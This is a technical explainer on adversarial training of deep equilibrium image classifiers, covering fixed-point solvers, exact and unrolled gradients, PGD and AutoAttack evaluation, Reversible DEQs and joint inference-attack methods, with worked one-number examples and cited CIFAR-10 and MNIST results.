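# Adversarial training and trajectory regularization of deep equilibrium models

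## What a deep equilibrium model is and what adversarial training does

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network with a single layer. It computes its output by solving an equation for a fixed point, a state that the layer leaves unchanged. An ordinary network instead passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced the design for language modelling, and later work applied it to images. Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input, using inputs altered in this way instead of the originals. Most work that combines the two uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

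### From a stack of layers to a fixed point

An explicit network is one with a fixed stack of layers, such as the image classifier ResNet-18. Each layer turns one internal state into the next. Two changes lead from there towards a DEQ. All layers share the same weights ("weight tying"), and every layer receives the original input x alongside the previous state ("input injection"). Starting from zero, the computation becomes

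z₀ = 0, z₁ = f(z₀; x), z₂ = f(z₁; x), and so on,

where f is the single shared layer, or cell. Sharing weights costs less than one might expect. As Bai and colleagues show, any deep network has a weight-tied equivalent of the same depth, with only a linear increase in width.

Now let the depth grow. Bai and colleagues observed that in certain weight-tied networks each further application of the cell changes the state less than the one before, until the state settles at a point z* that satisfies

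z* = f(z*; x).

A DEQ solves this equation directly. A final classification layer turns z* into a score for each class. Stacking a second DEQ on the first adds no representational power, because one larger DEQ can express the same function.

Applying a cell repeatedly does not always lead to a fixed point, as examples with single numbers show. Starting from zero, the cell f(z; x) = 0.5z + x produces the states x, 1.5x, 1.75x and so on, which approach the fixed point 2x. The cell 2z + x has a fixed point at −x, but from the same start its states are x, 3x, 7x and so on, which move away from it. The cell z + x has no fixed point unless x is zero.

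Real cells are nonlinear and their states contain thousands of numbers, but the same three outcomes are possible. Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* that little is known about whether DEQs in general have a fixed point, or whether it is unique. Designers rely on practical measures, such as normalising the cell's output to keep it within a limited range. Monotone DEQs, a restricted family, are guaranteed to have a unique fixed point, but this requires tight constraints on the layer. The models in this report are general DEQs, without this guarantee.

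### How a solver finds the fixed point

The simplest solver is plain iteration, which applies the cell repeatedly. It needs almost no memory, but it converges slowly or, as with 2z + x, not at all.

Broyden's method finds a root of g(z) = f(z; x) − z, which is a state z where g equals zero. It is based on Newton's method, which uses the slope of g to estimate where the root is. For f(z; x) = 2z + x, one Newton step from zero reaches the root, −x, exactly. In a large network the slope is a very large matrix, the Jacobian, and inverting it at every step would take too much computation. Broyden's method therefore approximates the inverse from the changes in z and g over the previous steps. Anderson acceleration, the other common choice, combines the last few states to produce the next one.

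Solvers stop when the error falls below a tolerance or when they reach a maximum number of iterations. The usual measure of error is the relative residual, which is the distance between f(z; x) and z divided by the size of f(z; x). It is near zero at a fixed point. The solver's last state, called the equilibrium state, is used as z* even if it doesn't solve the equation. The states before it are intermediate states, and the whole sequence, starting from zero, is the path.

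The design is attractive because it saves memory during training. Backpropagation in an explicit network requires the stored output of every layer, so memory grows with depth. At a fixed point, the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus, gives the gradient from z*, x and f alone. The formula doesn't depend on the solver's path, so backpropagation uses the same amount of memory however many iterations the solver ran. Bai and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 88% in their language experiments. However, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) point out in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* that Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration need memory to store their own updates or past states, both during and after training.

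The gradient comes from a second, linear fixed-point problem with its own solver. Papers therefore state two iteration limits, and a solver budget of 8/7 means eight iterations forward and seven backward. The gradient formula is correct only if the forward solver has reached a fixed point. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes DEQ gradients as approximate in practice and links this to unstable training.

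### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies, even though it is within a set distance of an image the network classifies correctly. The usual distance for CIFAR-10 is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. The standard limit of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People can barely see such a change, if at all.

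The standard way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes how a small change in each colour value would affect the classification loss, moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. PGD-10 takes ten such steps.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a training method. Their objective has two nested parts:

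minimise over weights θ the average of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss and y the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice PGD approximates the inner part: for each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the altered images. This is PGD-AT. A classical theorem by Danskin justifies the update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily anyway.

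PGD-AT improved robustness but lowered accuracy on unmodified images. Their wide residual network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after normal training. After PGD-AT, it reached 87.3% on unmodified images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy). Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks trained well on normal images. Because size can affect the result of adversarial training, a fair test of DEQs has to hold it fixed.

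*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a training method that makes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy explicit. The error rate under attack equals the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to change the prediction. The training loss therefore has two terms. The first rewards correct predictions on clean images, and the second, which has an adjustable weight, penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed version. Because changing this weight can raise one accuracy while lowering the other, robust accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step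 PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### When a robust accuracy can be trusted

Robust accuracy is always measured under a particular attack, and a weak attack overstates it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to reduce this problem. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square, makes up to 5,000 queries to the model. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. They present it as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the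 strongest possible attack.

Square is in the set because it never uses a gradient, so misleading gradients don't protect a model from it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Square Attack* as a random search that changes square patches at random positions and tracks the model's output scores.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven appeared robust because of gradient obfuscation. The attacker's gradients were wrong or uninformative, so PGD failed even though adversarial examples existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD-AT was among the defences that did not depend on obfuscation. The paper traced obfuscation to incorrect gradients (sometimes caused by numerical instability), randomness in the model, and very long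 chains of repeated computation in which gradients vanish or explode. One sign of obfuscation is that an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does.

The first of these causes can affect DEQs. If the solver stops short of a fixed point, the implicit gradient is wrong, and an attacker who relies on it will search in a poor direction. A ready-made attack also treats the DEQ like an ordinary network, using only the gradient at the equilibrium state and ignoring the solver's path to it. High robust accuracy under ready-made PGD is therefore weak evidence of a DEQ's robustness by itself.

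### Why a fixed point does not protect against a changed input

There was some reason to hope that DEQs would be robust without special training. Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) describe the idea in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*. If the fixed point z* is a local attractor, meaning that repeatedly applying the cell brings nearby states back to it, the model should be stable under small changes to its input.

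An attacker, however, changes the input x, not the state. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* that the starting state of a DEQ is always zero. Because x enters the cell at every iteration, changing it changes the equation and, in general, its solution.

A cell can reach the same fixed point from every starting state and still magnify changes in its input. In the one-number example, let f(z; x) = az + x, with a between 0 and 1. Every starting state leads to the fixed point x/(1 − a). Adding a small amount δ to the input moves the fixed point by δ/(1 − a), which is 2δ for a = 0.5 and 10δ for a = 0.9. In a full DEQ, the derivative of z* with respect to x contains a matrix inverse that corresponds to 1/(1 − a).

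Yang, Li and colleagues compare the states that plain iteration produces for a clean and a perturbed input. At each step, they bound the gap between the two states by the gap carried over from the previous step plus the new gap that the perturbed input adds. An attractor shrinks the carried-over gap but not the new one, which is added again at every iteration.

Their measurements on an adversarially trained DEQ fit this account. The relative residuals at the end of the path had similar distributions for clean and attacked images, so the solver converged about equally well on both. In the example path they plot, the attacked image still ended in a wrong prediction. An attack can succeed without disrupting convergence by making the solver converge to the wrong point.

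Yang, Pang and Liu attacked DEQ-Large, a model of about 10 million parameters that they had trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 92.53% on clean images and 0% under a ready-made PGD-10 attack. When they classified the attacked images from each intermediate state, accuracy was 2% at the first state and 0% at every later one. The first state classified only 38.81% of clean images correctly. Gradient obfuscation does not cast doubt on this result, because it can make a model look more robust than it is but never less.

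Gurumurthy and colleagues had found much the same with a smaller DEQ and the l2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each value. With a range of 1, PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.47% to 2.38%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 37.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 54.91%. Like explicit networks, then, DEQs need adversarial training, which makes them more robust but lowers their clean accuracy.

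### Equal size and equal compute

It is unclear whether DEQs benefit as much from adversarial training as explicit networks do. After normal training, DEQs are about as accurate as explicit networks of equal size. Bai and colleagues report 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a DEQ with 10 million parameters and 93.0% for a ResNet-18 of the same size. Yang, Pang and Liu describe the robustness of their adversarially trained DEQs as competitive with that of similar-sized explicit networks, but in a follow-up with Peng Li they write that it "still falls behind". There is also still little evidence. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) lists those two studies among earlier work on DEQ robustness, along with a group of papers that prove robustness guarantees, several of them for monotone DEQs.

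A fair comparison also has to account for computation. A DEQ reuses its weights, so its parameter count reveals little about how much computation it does. With a forward budget of eight iterations, the cell runs at least eight times for every image. Bai and colleagues reported that, before they added a term to stabilise the solver, an image DEQ was more than four times slower on the ImageNet benchmark than ResNet-101, an explicit network of comparable size and accuracy. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) reports that plain weight-tied networks beat DEQs in both accuracy and running time across three architectures on CIFAR-10 with normal training. Adversarial training multiplies any difference in running time, because every PGD step against a DEQ needs its own forward and backward solve. The comparison should therefore test whether adversarially trained DEQs match explicit networks of the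 same size, and whether they still do when both have the same amount of computation.

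## Choosing how to differentiate through the fixed point

Adversarial training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x for the attack and with respect to the weights θ for the update. With PGD-10, each batch needs ten input gradients and one weight gradient, so the chosen method runs eleven times, and each run adds computation and error. Adversarially trained DEQs have used two methods: the exact gradient, computed with the implicit function theorem, and the unrolled gradient, computed by backpropagating through a few extra applications of the cell.

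### The exact gradient

At a fixed point, z* = f(z*; x). When x changes slightly, z* moves so that the equation still holds, which means that both sides change by the same amount. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

dz*/dx = J · dz*/dx + ∂f/∂x.

Here J is the Jacobian of the cell at z*, the matrix of derivatives of every number in f(z; x) with respect to every number in z. The term with J is the effect of x through the state, and ∂f/∂x is its direct effect on the cell. Solving for dz*/dx gives

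dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x,

where I is the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is

dL/dx = ∂L/∂z* · (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x.

For the weights, ∂f/∂θ replaces ∂f/∂x and everything else stays the same.

The difficulty is the inverse. In a small ImageNet model that Bai and colleagues trained, the state held about 198,000 numbers per image, so J would have some 39 billion entries. The gradient doesn't require the inverse itself, though, only its product with ∂L/∂z*. Call this product u. Multiplying u = ∂L/∂z* · (I − J)⁻¹ by (I − J) and rearranging gives

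u = u · J + ∂L/∂z*.

This is another fixed-point problem, with u as the unknown. It is linear because J stays constant while u changes. Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration can solve it, and each iteration needs only the product u · J. Standard software computes that product by backpropagating u through one application of the cell, without building J. Multiplying the solution u by ∂f/∂x or ∂f/∂θ then gives the gradient.

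*DEFlow*, a reinforcement-learning method that still used this gradient in late 2026, requires a continuously differentiable cell and an invertible I − J for the result to be exact (*DEFlow*, 2026). The inverse exists unless J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. For the one-number cell az + x, J is a, so only a = 1 is excluded. The theorem applies even when plain iteration diverges, as it does for 2z + x. The fixed point of that cell is −x, and the formula gives the correct derivative, 1/(1 − 2) = −1.

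In practice, the forward and backward solvers must also have converged, and the convergence of both depends on the same matrix, J. Bai and colleagues explain that if the spectral radius of J (its largest absolute eigenvalue) is below 1, even plain iteration converges in both passes, given a good enough starting state in the forward pass. Convergence is slow when the spectral radius is close to 1. For example, with a = 0.95 and ∂L/∂z* = 1, the correct u is 20, but seven plain iterations from zero reach only 6.03. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* avoids this problem by restricting the cell so that each iteration is certain to shrink the error in both passes.

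Stronger solvers can still fail when the model's cell barely shrinks distances. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested Broyden's method in *On Training Implicit Models*, using a synthetic one-layer model whose cell shrank distances by an adjustable factor. With a factor of 0.9 and a forward relative residual below 0.00001, 20 backward iterations gave a gradient in almost the same direction as backpropagation through the whole forward pass (cosine similarity above 0.9999). As the factor approached 1, the backward solver diverged and the gradient tended to explode, and more iterations did not reliably improve its direction.

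### The unrolled gradient

Geng and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute, which they call the phantom gradient. The version that DEQ robustness studies use works as follows:

1. The forward solver runs as usual, without storing anything for backpropagation. The state it returns, ẑ₀, counts as a constant.
2. The cell runs k more times in damped steps, and the software records them: ẑₜ = (1 − λ)ẑₜ₋₁ + λf(ẑₜ₋₁; x).
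3. The loss uses the last state, ẑₖ, and ordinary backpropagation through the k steps gives the gradient.

The damping factor λ is above 0 and at most 1. At λ = 1 each step is an ordinary application of the cell, while a smaller value moves the state only part of the way toward the cell's output. Damping doesn't change the fixed points, so if the solver has returned an accurate z*, the extra steps leave it where it is and only provide a computation to differentiate.

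To see how this relates to the exact gradient, follow a small change in x through the steps. Each step multiplies the change already present in the state by B = (1 − λ)I + λJ, then adds the direct effect λ · ∂f/∂x. Starting from an accurate fixed point, k steps give

dẑₖ/dx = λ(I + B + B² + … + Bᵏ⁻¹) · ∂f/∂x.

If the powers of B shrink to zero, the infinite sum, including the factor λ, equals (I − J)⁻¹. The unrolled gradient is therefore the exact gradient cut off after k terms. Geng and colleagues prove that it converges to the exact gradient as k grows if the cell is a contraction, meaning it always brings two states closer together.

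More steps (a larger k) make the gradient more accurate but also more sensitive to a badly conditioned J. Stronger damping (a smaller λ) reduces this sensitivity but requires more steps for the same accuracy. For adversarial training, Yang, Pang and Liu chose k = 5 and λ = 0.5, the values Geng and colleagues had used for normal training on CIFAR-10. They used each gradient they tested for both the attack and the weight update. Yang, Li and colleagues estimate gradients along the path by starting the unrolling from an intermediate state.

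The Neumann version of the unrolled gradient computes the same sum but evaluates every term at the returned state instead of taking real steps. The two gradients agree at an exact fixed point. Jacobian-free backpropagation simplifies further by replacing the whole inverse with the identity matrix, which amounts to a single step with λ = 1. *i-DEQ* (2026) uses a first-order approximation of this kind to train a model that restores damaged images.

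### What five steps leave out

The cell f(z; x) = az + x shows how much the cut-off matters. The exact derivative of its fixed point is 1/(1 − a). For the unrolled gradient, B becomes the single number b = 1 − λ(1 − a), and the sum simplifies to

(1 − bᵏ)/(1 − a).

With k = 5 and λ = 0.5, a = 0.95 gives b = 0.975 and b⁵ ≈ 0.881. The unrolled derivative is then about 2.38, which is 12% of the exact value of 20. With a = 0, b is 0.5 and b⁵ is about 0.03, so the unrolled derivative is 0.97, close to the exact value of 1.

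In a full DEQ, the cell can behave differently along different directions of the state. Suppose one direction has a = 0.95 and another a = 0. The exact gradient weights them 20:1, while the unrolled gradient weights them about 2.5:1. More steps narrow the difference slowly. The unrolled derivative for a = 0.95 comes within 10% of the exact one only after 91 steps with λ = 0.5, or 45 without damping.

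When iterating the map moves away from the fixed point, the unrolled gradient can have the wrong sign. For 2z + x, it is 6.59, although the correct derivative is −1. Plain iteration of az + x converges for a between −1 and 1, and damping with λ = 0.5 extends this range to a between −3 and 1.

### Consequences for the attack

An l-infinity PGD step uses only the sign of each colour value's gradient. The unrolled gradient shrinks some directions more than others, and a single colour value usually affects many directions at once, so the shrinkage can change some of these signs and therefore the attack. Shrinking every direction equally would leave the attack unchanged.

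Suppose a colour value feeds equally into the two directions above, and the loss rises by 1 per unit along the slow direction (a = 0.95) and falls by 5 per unit along the fast one (a = 0). The exact gradient for this colour value is 20 − 5 = 15, so PGD raises the value, but with the unrolled gradient, 2.38 − 4.84 = −2.46, PGD lowers it. The two gradients have opposite signs whenever the slopes along the two directions oppose each other and the fast one is about 2.5 to 20 times as steep as the slow one.

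Geng and colleagues give a condition under which an approximate gradient has a positive inner product with the exact gradient. This supports using the approximation for weight updates, which take small steps along the gradient, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack using only the gradient's signs will increase the loss. For example, if the exact gradient is (1, −2, −2) and the estimate is (10, 1, 1), their inner product is 6. Yet an l-infinity step based on the estimate raises all three values equally, which changes the loss by 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 per unit of step size and makes the image easier to classify.

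The exact gradient does not necessarily produce the stronger attack. It describes how the true fixed point responds to the input, but the classifier uses whatever state the solver returns. If the solver has not converged along the slow direction after eight iterations, the returned state may respond much less than the factor of 20 suggests. In Yang, Pang and Liu's tests on adversarially trained DEQs, PGD with the unrolled gradient was about as strong as PGD with the exact gradient, or stronger. A robustness test should therefore try both gradients.

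### Consequences for training

The same cut-off limits the gradients with respect to the weights. In the linear example, a is a weight, and the derivative of the fixed point with respect to a is z*/(1 − a). As a approaches 1, this exact derivative grows without limit relative to z*, while the unrolled derivative levels off at kλz*, or 2.5z*. If a larger output reduces the loss, the exact gradient therefore pushes a towards 1 ever more strongly, and the unrolled gradient pushes much less. Bai and colleagues found that real DEQs drift in this direction during normal training, with the size of the Jacobian growing and fixed points becoming harder to find.

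This limit can't be the whole explanation, because the Neumann version shares it. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the spectral radius could grow without restriction under the Neumann version but stayed within a reasonable range under the unrolled gradient. One difference is that unrolling computes the loss from the state after k real steps. If the cell has become unstable, those steps move the state away from where the solver left it, which changes the loss, and the gradient can then correct the cell. The Neumann version computes the loss before any such steps, so the instability doesn't affect the loss.

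Geng and colleagues call the effect implicit Jacobian regularization. After training on ImageNet, the damped step had a spectral radius of around 1, while the cell's own spectral radius usually exceeded 1 but remained bounded. Both can hold at once, as in the linear example, where a = −3 gives a damped step with b = −1. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the extra freedom helps the model represent more functions. The regularizing effect itself has been observed but not proved.

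Bai and colleagues instead regularize explicitly, by adding a penalty on the size of J to the training loss. Yang, Pang and Liu used this penalty with both gradients, at a weight of 0.4 in their main experiments. Their DEQs trained with the unrolled gradient therefore had both kinds of regularization, so the stability of those models is not evidence that unrolling would be enough by itself.

### Memory, computation and convergence

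The methods compare as follows.

| Gradient | Work after the forward solve | Memory for backpropagation | What it assumes about convergence | Derivative for a = 0.95 and a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | A second solver, with one product u · J per iteration | One application of the cell, plus the solver's own storage | Both solvers have converged | 20 and 1 |
| Unrolled (k = 5, λ = 0.5) | Five damped steps, then backpropagation through them | Five applications of the cell | None for the five steps themselves; a nearby fixed point if it is to approximate the exact gradient | 2.38 and 0.97 |
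| Jacobian-free | One step, then backpropagation through it | One application of the cell | As for the unrolled gradient | 1 and 1 |

How much time unrolling saves depends on the backward solver it replaces. When the solver runs 8 forward and 7 backward iterations, unrolling replaces only those 7 backward iterations with five steps forward and back, and Yang, Pang and Liu's adversarial training ran about a quarter faster. Earlier DEQs used more than 30 backward iterations. On ImageNet, Geng and colleagues made the backward pass 12 times faster but total training only 1.7 times faster, because the forward solve takes as long with either gradient.

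The less accurate gradient did not harm normal training on images. With 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues reached 95.0% accuracy with the unrolled gradient and 93.8% with the exact one, although they also changed the optimiser. In language modelling, however, the unrolled gradient raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 24.0 to 25.7. In another version of the model with the explicit Jacobian penalty, the two gradients performed about equally well.

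The memory advantage of the exact gradient is smaller than the table suggests. An untrained cell often has no fixed point that the solver can find accurately, so training with the exact gradient usually starts by running the cell as an ordinary weight-tied network. In a tiny CIFAR-10 model with 170,000 parameters, this initial phase unrolled ten steps and used twice the memory of five-step unrolling. When Geng and colleagues skipped the phase, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.3%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

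The unrolled gradient makes this phase unnecessary. If the solver returns a poor state, the five steps act as a shallow weight-tied network that improves it, and backpropagation computes the correct gradient for those steps. This is not the gradient of the whole model, because the returned state also depends on x and θ and the method treats it as constant. The further that state is from a fixed point, the less we can learn from the five steps about the computation that produced it.

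### Reversible DEQs

McCallum and colleagues remove the dependence on convergence by differentiating the entire computation. Ordinary backpropagation could do this too, but it would have to store every state. Their Reversible DEQ recomputes the states instead. It keeps two copies of the state, y and z, which both start at zero and take turns:

yₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)yₙ + βf(zₙ; x)

zₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)zₙ + βf(yₙ₊₁; x)

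The constant β sets the size of the step. Because the update of z uses the new y, the last pair of states contains enough information to recover the previous pair:

zₙ = (zₙ₊₁ − βf(yₙ₊₁; x))/(1 − β)

yₙ = (yₙ₊₁ − βf(zₙ; x))/(1 − β)

For the cell 0.5z + x with x = 1 and β = 0.5, the first step gives y = 0.5 and z = 0.625. Reversing the step recovers the starting values, z = (0.625 − 0.5 × 1.25)/0.5 = 0 and then y = (0.5 − 0.5 × 1)/0.5 = 0. Training reverses the steps one at a time, recovering each pair, backpropagating through that step and discarding the pair. Memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps, but time grows in proportion to it.

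McCallum and colleagues call the resulting gradient exact, but in a different sense from the gradient given by the implicit function theorem. It is the gradient of the finite computation the model performed, whether or not that computation reached a fixed point. Four steps with β = 0.5 on the cell 0.95z + x produce the output 2.60x, far from the fixed point 20x. The reversible gradient is 2.60, which is correct for this output. The unrolled derivative of 2.38 is close to this value but applies to a different case, in which the solver has already returned 20x.

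The model therefore doesn't need extra iterations to make its gradient valid. Each step evaluates the cell twice. On CIFAR-10, a Reversible DEQ with 10 million parameters reached 94.4% accuracy with eight evaluations per image scale, while an earlier DEQ of the same size reached 93.8% with 15. With so few steps, the model's accuracy may come more from being a good weight-tied network than from finding a fixed point, which would fit the finding in *Revisiting Implicit Models* that plain weight-tied networks outperform DEQs.

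Reversing the steps amplifies rounding errors because each backward step divides by 1 − β. With β = 0.8, the value used for CIFAR-10, each step multiplies them by five. McCallum and colleagues limit this growth by doing the solver's additions and subtractions in 64-bit precision. They found that values of β between 0.5 and 0.9 worked well.

No published work appears to train a Reversible DEQ adversarially. McCallum and colleagues report results only on unmodified data, and the survey of DEQ robustness research in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* lists no such study. The design would suit adversarial training because PGD would follow the gradient of the computation that classifies the image, including every intermediate state, so neither an unconverged solver nor an omitted gradient path would make the attack's gradients inaccurate. It is not known whether the trained model would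 also be more robust.

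## Generating adversarial examples during training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into generating the adversarial images. PGD-10 uses ten of the eleven gradients computed for each batch, and each gradient requires its own forward and backward solve. With the exact gradient and a solver budget of 8/7, one batch takes up to 88 applications of the cell in the forward solver and 77 products u · J in the backward solver. The attack accounts for 80 of those applications and 70 of those products, or 91% of each.

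The attack takes the same share in an explicit network, but each gradient there requires a fixed amount of computation. In a DEQ, a larger solver budget slows down all eleven gradients. When Yang, Pang and Liu trained a DEQ of about 10 million parameters with the exact gradient, it processed 28.3 images per second with a budget of 8/7 and 5.3 with 50/50. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would therefore take about half an hour at 8/7 and 2.6 hours at 50/50.

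### The ordinary loop

Yang, Pang and Liu start with a phase of normal training on unmodified images. PGD-AT then repeats these steps for each batch, which in their case holds 96 images:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ within the allowed range of 8/255.
2. Run the forward solver on x + δ from the zero state, for at most eight iterations.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, using either up to seven backward iterations or five damped, unrolled steps.
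4. Take a PGD step of 2/255 on each colour value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Solve for the state of the final image, compute the gradient with respect to the weights by the same method, and update the weights.

Some of this work looks avoidable. The solver starts again from zero at each step, even though a step changes each colour value by at most 2/255 and so will often move the fixed point only slightly. The loop also solves two fixed-point problems for each intermediate image, then immediately replaces that image.

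### Solving and attacking at the same time

Gurumurthy and colleagues proposed joint inference and input optimization (JIIO), which changes the image while the solver is still running. It updates three quantities together: the state z, the perturbation δ and the adjoint variable u. The adjoint is the vector u that the backward solver computes for the exact gradient. For an attack, the updates are

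z ← (1 − α₁)z + α₁f(z; x + δ)

u ← (1 − α₂)u + α₂(u · J + ∂L/∂z)

δ ← P[δ + α₃u · ∂f/∂x]

The first line is a damped forward iteration, the second a damped backward iteration, and the third a gradient step on the image. The plus sign in the third line increases the loss. Tasks that minimise a loss over the input, such as restoring a damaged image, use a minus sign. P projects δ onto the allowed range. If δ is longer than the l2 limit ε, P shortens it to length ε, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

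Each iteration applies the cell once and backpropagates through it once, which gives both u · J and u · ∂f/∂x. The three updates together act as the cell of a larger DEQ with the state (z, u, δ), so a standard solver can speed up the iteration. Gurumurthy and colleagues used Anderson acceleration with a memory of 20 past states. For CIFAR-10 they set α₁, α₂ and α₃ to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1.

A one-number example shows the updates at work. Let the cell be 0.5z + x with x = 1, let the loss be z itself, and let δ range from −1 to 1. The strongest attack is δ = 1, which gives z = 4 and u = 2. Starting from zero, with step sizes of 1, 1 and 0.5 and no acceleration, the iteration produces

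| Iteration | z | u | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 1.875 | 1 |

The perturbation reaches its final value at the third iteration, although z is still far from 4. JIIO saves time because a rough gradient is often enough to move the image in the right direction.

### The attack as a constrained problem

The same updates follow from treating the attack as a constrained optimization problem: maximise L(z, y) over z and δ, subject to z = f(z; x + δ) and the limit on δ. The Lagrangian, which combines the loss and the fixed-point constraint in one expression, is

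L(z, y) + u · (f(z; x + δ) − z).

At a solution, the Lagrange multiplier u measures how much the loss would rise if the cell's output rose slightly. Setting the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to u to zero gives the forward equation, z = f(z; x + δ), and setting its derivative with respect to z to zero gives the backward equation, u = u · J + ∂L/∂z. The derivative with respect to δ is u · ∂f/∂x, the direction in which the third update moves the image. This derivative is zero at a solution inside the allowed range, but at a solution on the boundary it points straight outwards, so the projection undoes the step.

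These conditions also hold where the loss has a minimum or a saddle point, so a solver can satisfy them and still return a poor attack. Gurumurthy and colleagues point out this problem in Broyden's method, which searches for any point where the conditions hold. In their comparison on image reconstruction, Anderson acceleration did much better. The version they chose reached the lowest loss but fluctuated, so at the end they selected an iterate that balanced a good objective value against a small error in the conditions.

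Convergence is harder than for an ordinary DEQ because the three updates interfere with each other. A change in δ moves the fixed point that z is approaching, a change in z alters the equation for u, and a change in u alters the direction of the δ update. Gurumurthy and colleagues can guarantee convergence for small steps only if the joint system is strongly monotone, which is difficult to translate into a condition on the cell. Yang, Pang and Liu criticise JIIO for the same coupling.

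The cell 0.5z + x again shows the effect. Suppose the loss is −½(z − t)², which is highest when the state equals a target t, and t is reachable within the allowed range. Gradient ascent converges for step sizes below 0.5 if it solves for the fixed point before every step. The joint iteration, without damping or acceleration, converges only for α₃ below about 0.116. With larger steps, δ overshoots because its updates use outdated values of z and u. Each joint update takes less computation, but the updates may have to be smaller and more numerous.

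### Reusing the adjoint for the weight update

Once JIIO has converged, the weight gradient needs no further solve. The attack and the weight update use the same loss, one raising it and the other lowering it, so the converged adjoint u* serves for both:

dL/dθ = u* · ∂f/∂θ,

which takes one backpropagation through one application of the cell. (Gurumurthy and colleagues write the attack as minimising −L, which reverses the sign of the adjoint, so they reverse it back for the weight update.)

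The saving in solver work is modest, since the ordinary loop with PGD-10 uses only one of its eleven pairs of solves for the weights. The larger benefit is that training doesn't have to differentiate through the joint iteration, which would require second derivatives because the iteration contains derivatives of the cell. Training could not avoid second derivatives this way if the outer loss were unrelated to the attack's objective. TRADES is an intermediate case because its attack maximises only the penalty on differing predictions. The adjoint would supply the perturbed image's part of the weight gradient, but the clean image would still need its own solves.

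Reuse also depends on convergence. In the table above, the derivative of the loss with respect to the cell's weight of 0.5 is u · z. Its correct value for δ = 1 is 2 × 4 = 8, but at the third iteration it is 1.75 × 2.25, or about 3.9. Stopping at that iteration would give the right adversarial input but less than half of the correct weight gradient.

### What the experiments found

Gurumurthy and colleagues tested JIIO on multiscale DEQs, which process an image at several resolutions at once. Their small models used two resolutions with 24 channels each. They trained for 10 epochs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for 20 on CIFAR-10, with an l2 range of 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

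| Dataset | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Under JIIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.45 | 80.1 | 65.88 |
| MNIST | PGD | 99.18 | 96.53 | 95.74 |
| MNIST | JIIO | 99.32 | 95.74 | 96.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 78.47 | 2.38 | 3.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 54.91 | 37.4 | 36.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | JIIO | 55.54 | 37.31 | 37.77 |

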